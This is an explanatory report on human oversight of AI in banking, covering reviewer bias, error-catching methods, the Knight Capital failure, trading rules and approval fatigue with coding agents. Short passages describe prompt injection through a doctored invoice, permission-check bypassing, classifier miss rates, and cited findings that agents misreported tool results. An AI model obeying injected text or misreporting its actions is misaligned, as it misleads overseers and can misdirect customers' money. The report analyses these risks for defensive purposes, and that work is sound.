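Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, but they generally call for reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green doubts that conditions like these are enough.

He finds little evidence that decisions improve when people can overrule an algorithm, see explanations of its predictions or receive training. Judges in several American jurisdictions could overrule risk scores, and they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Explanations haven't made people better at using an algorithm's predictions, and in some studies they increased trust in wrong ones. Training hasn't eliminated automation bias.

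Green's larger complaint is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that would otherwise have to fix or abandon a bad tool can keep it by adding a reviewer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, to inform a sentence but not to determine it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is circular, because a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them.

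A bank that says its memos are "only informing" the officer has a somewhat better defense, because a memo can save time without changing decisions. The bank would then have to show that officers make the same decisions with and without the memos, for instance with the blind comparison of officers described earlier.

Oversight can also leave frontline staff taking the blame for a system's failures, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives because they put the system into use.

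Much of his evidence concerns predictions that a reviewer can't look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer can check the date of a final van payment in the file, and the law students in the Los Angeles experiment were good at finding such dates. His pessimism therefore seems too strong for the facts in a memo, but about right for a sentence like "resembles borrowers who later defaulted".

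His proposed remedy is useful in either case. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Until then, everyone would assume that the oversight didn't work. Researchers would test lay volunteers first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the staff who will do the job. The public or a democratically accountable body would approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards.

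A private bank doesn't have voters, but its board could demand the same proof by refusing to launch the memo tool until officers had caught an acceptable share of known errors in, say, 100 old files. This test wouldn't answer every objection. Green warns that effective oversight can make an unjust system harder to challenge, and a bank could state every applicant's debts correctly while still judging applicants on something it shouldn't consider.

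### Judging the file before reading the draft

Hiding the memo at first is one way to protect an officer's judgement. The officer reads the tax returns and statements, enters the monthly profit, the debts and a provisional answer, and then sees the memo. If the officer has written "van loan, ended March" and the memo lists the loan as running, the software can highlight the mismatch.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a test in which pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue images before seeing an AI's estimate, and could then revise. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own figure and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average was 0.51, so an expert who began at 40% and then saw 60% would typically end near 50%. Splitting the difference is sensible when both estimates are equally good, but the experts moved towards the AI's figure whether it was better or worse than their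 own, and time pressure seemed to strengthen this tendency.

Judging first therefore doesn't remove the draft's influence, but it leaves a record of the officer's answers before and after seeing the draft, which the bank can compare on every file. The method may also work better for debts than for estimates, because there is no midpoint between "ended in March" and "still running", so the officer has to look up the answer.

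The method takes up most of the time the memo was supposed to save. A bank could limit it to the two or three facts most likely to change the decision, or use it on a random tenth of files.

### Making the reviewer stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports the best-known test with AI, which had 199 online participants.

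Participants saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI got the ingredient right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
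|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled participants' success rate when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait.

Forcing also made almost no difference overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered participants' scores by about five percentage points when the AI was right. A drop that small could be chance. If it is real, forcing would do more harm than good with a memo tool that makes errors in only 5% of memos, because losing five points on the correct memos would outweigh a 19-point gain on the wrong ones.

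Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried the idea on longer documents. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts from GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake. One group was asked to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third to do both, and a fourth to do neither.

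The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and significantly less often than the "what if" group. But none of the groups given an exercise did significantly better than the group without one. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a bank shouldn't choose a design by asking officers which one they like.

For the baker's memo, the software might display a question about which debts are counted as still running in the affordability figure. That could send an officer to the right page and take perhaps a minute. But participants in these experiments each spent an hour or less on the tasks, and an officer who sees the same question 40 times a day will probably learn to click through it.

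### Checking claims against sources

A more direct method is to split the memo into separate claims and link each one to a passage in the file. The officer marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing from the source. To find omissions such as the overdraft, the officer then works in the other direction, listing the regular payments and credit lines in the statements and looking for them in the memo.

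Asking the model to explain why it listed the van loan produces more generated text, which may contain the same mistake. The source statements existed before the model ran, so they are independent of its mistakes. This may be why quotations from the file seem to have helped the law students, while explanations did little in the studies that Green reviewed.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of how checking time affects the result:

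share of errors found = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here V is the number of minutes spent checking, and κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. If κ is 20, a reviewer finds 71% of errors in 25 minutes and 95% in 60. If linked sources halve κ to 10, the reviewer finds 92% in 25 minutes. Halving κ improves the catch rate as much as doubling the checking time.

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a caught error takes 10 minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only while the chance of a remaining error is above κ ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. A reviewer who weighs these times correctly stops at that point, whether the AI made errors in 5% of drafts or 20%. A better AI makes the work faster, but fewer errors reach customers only if checking takes less time, the stakes rise, or the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that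 a bank would need 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is that low.

This is theory from a single-author preprint. It assumes that each draft has at most one important error and that a reviewer is equally likely to find it in any minute of searching, which is doubtful for a mistake that can only be caught by reading page 31. Still, it suggests that a bank choosing between a slightly more accurate model and better links to the statements should seriously consider the better links.

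### Planting errors

Many airports already test their baggage screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb or other prohibited item into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reacts. This gives the airport a detection rate and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. Seeing threats more often also helps screeners catch them, because people tend to miss things they rarely see.

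A bank can plant errors in its memos in the same way, but the errors have to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some inserted images look artificial, which could undermine the test.

A bank that tests its officers by planting only wrong figures won't learn whether they notice omissions, such as a missing overdraft. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar problem in an attempt to plant 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The original errors were so basic that the AI systems caught them easily. Making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

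Planted errors can also show how long people can concentrate. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. *Science Security* (2023), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more items after ten minutes. Reading statements is a different task, so a bank would have to compare its own officers' catch rates early and late in the day.

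The main drawback is that officers spend time reviewing memos that serve no customer. The bank should tell staff that it plants errors. Managers shouldn't punish individuals for their results, because an officer who sees six or seven planted errors a month may well catch three instead of five by chance.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors, two independent reviewers should catch 84%, because the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because both people find the same errors hard. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy one and a 30% chance of catching a hard one. One reviewer still catches 60% on average, but two catch only 75%. The gain may shrink further if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has approved the memo. The two-person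 flight crews described earlier did no better than individuals.

A second reading is therefore most useful when the reader works from the statements without seeing the earlier verdict. It also nearly doubles the cost, so banks will be tempted to give the job to another model. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs against American company filings. When he told it that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. He tested only one model, but the result suggests that an AI reviewer can also rely too much on the drafter, at least when given bad information.

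### What override rates can and can't reveal

European and British data protection guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often, according to Green. A bank might respond by aiming for a healthy-looking override rate, which would be a mistake. Suppose three teams each review 1,000 memos, 50 of which are wrong:

| Team | Override rate | Errors corrected | Correct memos spoiled | Wrong outcomes left |
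|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 3% | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| C | 20% | 45 | 155 | 160 |

Without any review, 50 outcomes would be wrong. Teams A and B have the same rate, but A removes 30 errors and B adds 20. Team C looks the most independent but adds the most errors. However, a 20% rate would be excellent if a bad update had put errors in 200 memos and the team had found them all.

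To interpret the override rate, the bank has to recheck a sample of the overrides and a sample of the memos that officers accepted. The rate is more useful as a warning sign, because a sudden change after a model update is a reason to investigate. The bank should also separate overrides by direction and type of customer, to see whether its officers mostly turn "approve" into "decline" for one group of applicants. Green cites evidence of a similar pattern in American courts, where judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

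### Singapore's handbooks

Singapore has produced some of the more practical guidance for banks. In March 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a toolkit that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms had developed through Project MindForge (MAS, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). The toolkit is not binding. Its main handbook contains 17 "considerations", each with suggested practices (Hogan Lovells, *From principles to practice*).

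The toolkit includes case studies from DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank, and other firms (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). DBS has separately described a system much like the baker's, but on a larger scale. According to Computer Weekly, a chain of roughly 70 to 80 AI agents assembles the credit memos for the bank's large corporate customers. This work used to take a relationship manager days, partly because it meant reading documents such as a 120-page annual report.

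Access to sources is especially important when the chain of agents is that long. If an early agent misreads a debt, later agents may repeat the error, and comparing their summaries won't reveal it. The reviewer has to be able to check the debt against the annual report.

A second handbook, the *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026) from the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), appeared four days after the toolkit, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. It draws on work by banks including DBS, HSBC and JP Morgan, and concentrates on generative AI, whereas the toolkit also covers older kinds of AI.

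The central bank's draft guidelines, published for consultation in November 2025, say that staff who monitor AI should have the necessary capabilities and authority, Hogan Lovells reports. These requirements cover two of the five conditions, but a bank still has to work out how many files such a person can review. Under the draft, banks should also grade each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Grading individual memos in much the same way could help a bank that doesn't have enough reviewers.

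### How many reviewers 1,000 memos need

Suppose the bank has 1,000 memos to review each month and six reviewers, who each have 130 hours a month for this work. That gives it 780 hours, or about 47 minutes per memo. Checking the debts takes 20 minutes, as before, but a proper check takes 60 because it also includes checking income, looking for missing items and sometimes calling the customer. The bank therefore needs 1,000 hours a month, which means eight reviewers.

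If it can't hire two more people, it can divide the memos by risk:

| | Memos | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 300 | 90 | 450 |
| Lower risk | 700 | 25 | 292 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 742 |

Six reviewers can do this with 38 hours to spare. Reviewing 40 planted memos in the same mix would take about 30 of those hours.

The staff have enough time for this plan, but it may not catch more errors than giving every memo 47 minutes. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong memos are in the higher-risk group and κ is 20 minutes throughout. By Lijo's formula, about six errors get through under the plan, compared with five if every memo gets equal time. The long checks find nearly every error in the higher-risk group, but the short checks miss 29% of those in the lower-risk group. Dividing the memos still makes sense if errors in the higher-risk group do much more harm, or if the lower-risk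 files are simpler. With a κ of 10 minutes for those files, only about two errors get through.

The bank should therefore sort memos by how hard they are to check as well as by loan size. A bank that used size alone might give the baker's €40,000 application 25 minutes, though there are good reasons to give it 90: the applicant is self-employed, there is a year of statements to check, and the recommendation is to refuse.

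### A sign-off record for the baker's memo

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there repeat the review. Software can fill in the times and version numbers, but the officer has to write the findings. A log showing that page 31 was open on the screen doesn't prove that anyone read it. A note that the van payments stopped in March is much better evidence, because it contradicts the memo.

The record below shows how the review might have gone if the officer had enough time. The names and the additional figures are invented.

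| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | No. 48213, self-employed baker, €40,000 over five years at 7% |
| Draft | Memo version 1, 20 January, 10:12; the file includes the prompt and model version |
| Reviewer | M. Keller, loan officer, with authority to approve or refuse up to €75,000 alone |
| Documents | Three tax returns; 144 pages of statements, January to December; credit report |
| Keller's view before reading the memo | "Probably approve. Profit about €2,900 a month, no loan payments since spring." |
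| Time | 71 minutes of the 90 available |
| Second reader | P. Lindqvist, whom the software chose at random, checked the debts without seeing Keller's notes and agreed |
| Not checked | Accounts at other banks; the baker says there are none |
| Decision | Keller approved €40,000 on 20 January at 14:40, before the bank sent the offer |

| What the memo said | What Keller checked it against | What Keller found | What Keller changed |
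|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit is €2,900 a month | Tax returns | €104,400 over 36 months, so correct | Nothing |
| Van loan costs €900 a month | Statements, pages 7 and 31 to 144; call to the baker | Last payment in March | Deleted the loan from current debts |
| New repayments are €790 a month | The bank's loan calculator | Correct | Nothing |
| Repayments take almost 40% of available income | Keller's own calculation | €790 ÷ €2,900 = 27%, below the 35% limit | Corrected the figure |
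| Nothing about an overdraft | All the statements | Up to €1,200 overdrawn in February, clear since April | Added the overdraft |
| Account "resembles that of borrowers who later defaulted" | No source available | Impossible to check | Deleted the sentence and gave it no weight |
| Recommendation: decline | The corrected memo and the bank's lending policy | The loan meets the policy | Changed to "approve €40,000" |

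## What changes when the system can execute?

Keller deleted the van loan from the baker's memo, and nobody outside the bank saw the mistake. The bank now has to pay out the €40,000. Suppose the bank gives that job to an AI agent, which reads the loan agreement, finds the account numbers and sends the money without anyone approving each payment.

### A wrong sentence and a wrong transfer

Under the agreement, €26,000 is to go directly to the oven supplier. The agent takes the account number from an invoice the baker forwarded by email, but a fraudster has intercepted the email and changed the number, so the agent pays the fraudster.

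The mistake in the memo did no damage because nobody acted on the memo until Keller made a decision. The model drafted it at 10:12 and Keller decided at 14:40, so for almost four and a half hours the van loan was only an entry in a file. The agent, however, might read the invoice and pay it in the same second. Euro-area banks have had to offer instant payments since October 2025, and the money arrives within ten seconds.

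Text is also easy to correct. Keller only had to delete a line, whereas the bank has to ask the receiving bank to return the €26,000. That usually requires the account holder's consent, which a fraudster won't give. Many actions fall in between and get harder to reverse with time. If the bank wrongly refuses the loan, it can apologise and approve it the next day with little harm done, but not after the old oven has failed.

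Human speed also limits the number of mistakes. An officer who spends 25 minutes on each file handles 18 a day, so a misunderstanding that starts on Monday morning has affected at most 18 applicants by the evening. Software can work much faster, but the number of applicants still limits how many people a lending agent can wrongly refuse. A payment or trading agent can start more transactions itself. Suppose an agent sends a supplier €500, receives no confirmation because of a network fault, and tries again 20 times a minute. After 45 minutes it has paid out €450,000, whereas a clerk would probably have called someone after the third attempt.

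loss ≈ actions per minute × share that are wrong × loss per wrong action × minutes until someone stops it

Requiring approval for each action keeps the first number small and may reduce the second. A bank that removes the approval step has to control the loss another way.

Financial firms long ago stopped having a person approve each action where that would be too slow. Card companies' software accepts or declines a purchase while the shopper waits, and standing orders pay the rent every month without anyone reviewing them. Share trading has some of the most detailed rules for automated execution and one of its best-documented failures.

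### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fault was in ordinary code and involved no generative AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the events. It is a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

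The fault began years earlier in a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which left nothing to make Power Peg stop, and did not retest the feature. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

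In 2012 Knight wrote new code to handle orders for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on older code called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Its staff began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

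At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, and the server sent small orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router. Knight executed more than four million trades, covering 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders. Approving four million orders at one per second would take a person 46 days without a break.

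Knight had humans on the loop. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened. The tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account receiving the shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

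Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight unintentionally held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, so it owed shares it did not have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other investors therefore got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to close most of its positions at a loss.

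The loss works out at about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The SEC's findings suggest several places where Knight could have prevented it or cut it short:

| Missing control | What it might have done |
|---|---|
| A second technician's check of the installation | Found the eighth server before trading began |
| Alerts based on the error emails | Given staff almost 90 minutes' warning |
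| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Detected that 212 orders had become millions |
| A firm-wide capital limit connected to the router | Blocked further orders, whatever the cause |
| Instructions on when to disconnect | Shortened the 45 minutes |

This list does not include approval of each order. People would have been most useful before the market opened, when one technician could have checked another's work in minutes. Once the router was running, Knight needed an automatic limit, or someone with clear instructions to switch it off.

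### What the trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, has an erroneous price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

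Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar error.

The reviews behind the certificate were a bigger problem. Staff had mainly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They had also missed a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, much less than the trading loss, in its first case under the market access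 rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the EU's detailed requirements for algorithmic trading. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market, then launch it with limits on things such as the number and value of its orders. Once it is running, automatic controls reject orders that are too large or too far from the market price.

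Two other requirements seem to fit Knight's failure closely. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut itself down until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" to withdraw some or all of its outstanding orders in an emergency. Monitoring systems must generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, so the firm doesn't rely on someone to remember the limits.

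Each year the firm must assess its algorithms, its approval process and its plans for keeping the business running, among other things, according to the text on Better Regulation, a legal database. As part of the assessment, it tests whether its systems can handle twice their recent peak in message traffic. Internal auditors then check the resulting report, and senior management approves it. The assessment must also cover algorithms bought from vendors, so the firm can't leave responsibility for them to the vendor.

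Under both the American and European rules, people sign off on the system that generates orders rather than on each order. A person approves the algorithm, the limits and the annual review, and the software can then send millions of orders. Knight's certificate shows that people can approve a whole system as carelessly as they approve a single memo.

ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing in February on how national supervisors should apply the EU rules on algorithmic trading. It covers testing, governance, outsourcing and the controls that block bad orders, and briefly discusses AI. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the briefing isn't binding, but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

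### Do the trading rules fit AI agents?

EU rules on algorithmic trading probably already cover an AI agent that trades shares. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes a broad test that excludes algorithms that only choose where to send an order or process a finished trade. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that human involvement doesn't necessarily take trading outside the definition. If a language model chooses how many shares to buy and a trader clicks "approve", the bank may well be doing algorithmic trading.

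The underlying EU rules don't mention AI. Firms should still consider how AI affects their trading algorithms in the annual self-assessment, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*. Neither RTS 6 nor the market access rule covers lending or ordinary payments, so they don't apply to the baker's €40,000. Banks must also control operational risk in those areas, but under more general rules.

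It is less clear whether the same approach would work for lending and payment agents. A trading algorithm can do only a few things, such as place, change or cancel an order. Its inputs are mostly numbers, and the firm can replay a year of market data to see what it would have done. An agent told to "complete the baker's loan" has to interpret that goal. It might email the supplier, ask for a missing document, change the payee or split a payment in two.

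Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every such sequence in advance, and that thorough testing costs more than most organisations that use agents can afford. They also cite research in which agents called real tools with the wrong details or misreported what a tool returned.

Agents also read text written by strangers. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account, which is called prompt injection. Manipulators also try to fool trading algorithms by placing orders they intend to cancel, but they can't give the algorithms a new goal.

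On the other hand, Knight's router was narrow and testable, and Knight still hadn't tested the part that failed. A capital limit would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood Power Peg. A limit can also stop an agent, because the harness that executes its tool calls can add up the payments regardless of what the model generates. A limit of €100,000 a day would have stopped the repeated €500 payments after ten minutes instead of 45.

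That limit would not have stopped the €26,000 payment to the fraudster, which was for an ordinary amount and purpose. To catch it, the bank has to check the payee. Banks in the euro area must now compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match. An agent would need a rule to stop at that warning, set in the harness, where the model can't override it.

Some harmful actions involve no payment, so a cap on payments would not prevent them. For example, an agent could email the baker's tax returns to the wrong person. The trading precedent is therefore a good guide to limiting how much an agent can lose, but it is little help in judging whether the agent has interpreted its task correctly.

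### Approval fatigue

A bank could try to close these gaps by making the agent ask permission before every action. Suppose the agent takes 15 steps to complete a loan, from opening the file to sending the money, and one officer supervises 18 loans a day. The officer then receives 270 requests a day, of which perhaps 18 are to send money and most of the rest are harmless. After a few days, the officer is likely to start clicking "yes" out of habit, which researchers call approval fatigue.

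Software developers have the most experience of approving an AI system's actions, because coding agents often ask before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, though.

Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would refuse a planted dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

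Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software classifies each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053. Testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the software and a tester would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product and benefits if customers let agents run for longer. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and an officer sending real money might be more careful. But even an officer three times as good at catching dangerous requests would still let most of them through.

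Frequent permission requests also encourage people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that can control the computer. A bank's officers may not have that option, but they may press managers for it.

People seem to review a whole plan more carefully than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more errors, since they may reject a good plan because they prefer a different approach. But the difference suggests that a bank should ask the officer to approve a payment once, showing the amount, the payee and the source of the account number, instead of asking 15 times.

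Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach they call batch review, in which a person reviews a whole logical unit of work after the agent finishes it. For a payment, the agent would have to prepare the transfer without sending it.

Anthropic instead replaced most approvals with its automatic check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans from August. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

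### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues think approval fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. She argued that operators lose practice while a machine does the routine work, so they are least prepared to take over when it fails.

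Agents may make this worse because the person using the agent often also has to check its work. They have to follow plans, tool calls and results that the agent generates faster than anyone can read, and tired supervisors then accept whatever sounds confident.

Mitchell and colleagues say these approvals could also affect the model. Suppose a bank counts each approval as a success and trains its agent on the results. Tired officers tend to approve short, fluent plans, so training makes such plans more common and the officers find even less to question, even if nobody intends this. They describe this as a potential feedback loop but have no direct evidence of one in a deployed system. Their position paper reviews other people's research and includes no new experiment.

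The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. Anthropic's figures suggest that many people do adapt, but by switching off the authorisation requests.

Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that clearer explanations and better logs would be enough, because someone still has to stay alert to read them. They propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and keeping the approver separate from anyone who benefits from the approval. An employer could also monitor whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance. These ideas are sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes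 from older kinds of automation.

### How developers supervise software agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not fully independent.

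Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers listed things it must never delete, worked out a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. When they stepped in, they found it hard to correct the agent, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the instructions and begin again.

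Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that users didn't need to watch constantly because the tasks were small. Even so, the users were experienced and probably understood agents better than most loan officers do. A bank that describes an officer as a human on the loop shouldn't assume that the officer is watching.

The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work, and each has a plausible equivalent in a bank:

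| Developers' shortcut | What a loan officer might do |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan in place of its work | Approve "pay the oven supplier" without checking the account number |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Assume that a payment below the limit must be right |
| Skim the output and the agent's summary | Read "supplier paid" and move on |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its reading of a contract in a foreign language |

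One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he told the researchers. Another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and a third let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would depend on. The study is too small to show how common each habit is, and agents have since taken on longer tasks, which are harder to review.

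The developers could leave most of the checking until the end because unreleased code can be checked later, and they can usually restore an earlier version. An officer who reviewed the bank's payments at five o'clock might notice the altered invoice straight away, but the bank would have sent the €26,000 hours earlier.

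## Where do financial supervisors stand on execution by AI?

Financial supervisors broadly agree that a bank answers for the payments its AI agent sends, including the €26,000 that went to the fraudster. They disagree about whether someone should have to approve such a payment first, and about how much guidance to give while banks are still learning to use agents. There are four main positions:

| Position | Main supporters | What it would mean for the €26,000 |
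|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential decision | Bank of Thailand | An officer approves the payment before the agent sends it |
| Risk determines when a person must approve | Financial Stability Board, Monetary Authority of Singapore | An officer approves it if the amount, the payee or something else makes it risky |
| Someone is accountable for the whole process | Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board | A manager answers for how the bank checks all its payments |
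| Existing duties are enough for now | US banking agencies | The bank chooses its own controls, and examiners judge how well it manages its risks |

These positions overlap. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), for instance, ties controls to risk and also expects boards and senior managers to be accountable for how their firms use AI.

### A person approves every consequential decision

Under the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI, a system may prepare a consequential decision, but a person has to approve it. Hong Kong's authorities have asked for similar human involvement in narrower cases. In 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. The same year, the city's securities regulator asked firms to have a person check the accuracy of a model's output in high-risk uses such as investment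 advice.

The best reason for such a rule is that approval may be the last chance to stop a mistake like the €26,000 payment. The rule is also easy to enforce, since an examiner can ask who approved a payment and when. It also preserves the veto many consumers seem to want. In the survey for the Mills Review, more people were willing to use an AI that acts only with their permission than one that acts by itself.

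The number of decisions makes human checking difficult. Suppose a bank's agents send 2,000 payments a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 100 hours a day, so the bank would need 14 people who do nothing else. It will be tempted to employ four, who would have less than a minute for each payment. Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more often after many harmless requests, and approvers hurried through 500 payments a day each could become less reliable in the same way.

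A lot also depends on what counts as "consequential". Refusing the baker's loan clearly does. Sending a supplier €500 usually doesn't, but it does if a faulty agent repeats the payment hundreds of times. Asking for one more document seems trivial, but it can be consequential if the delay lasts until the baker's old oven fails.

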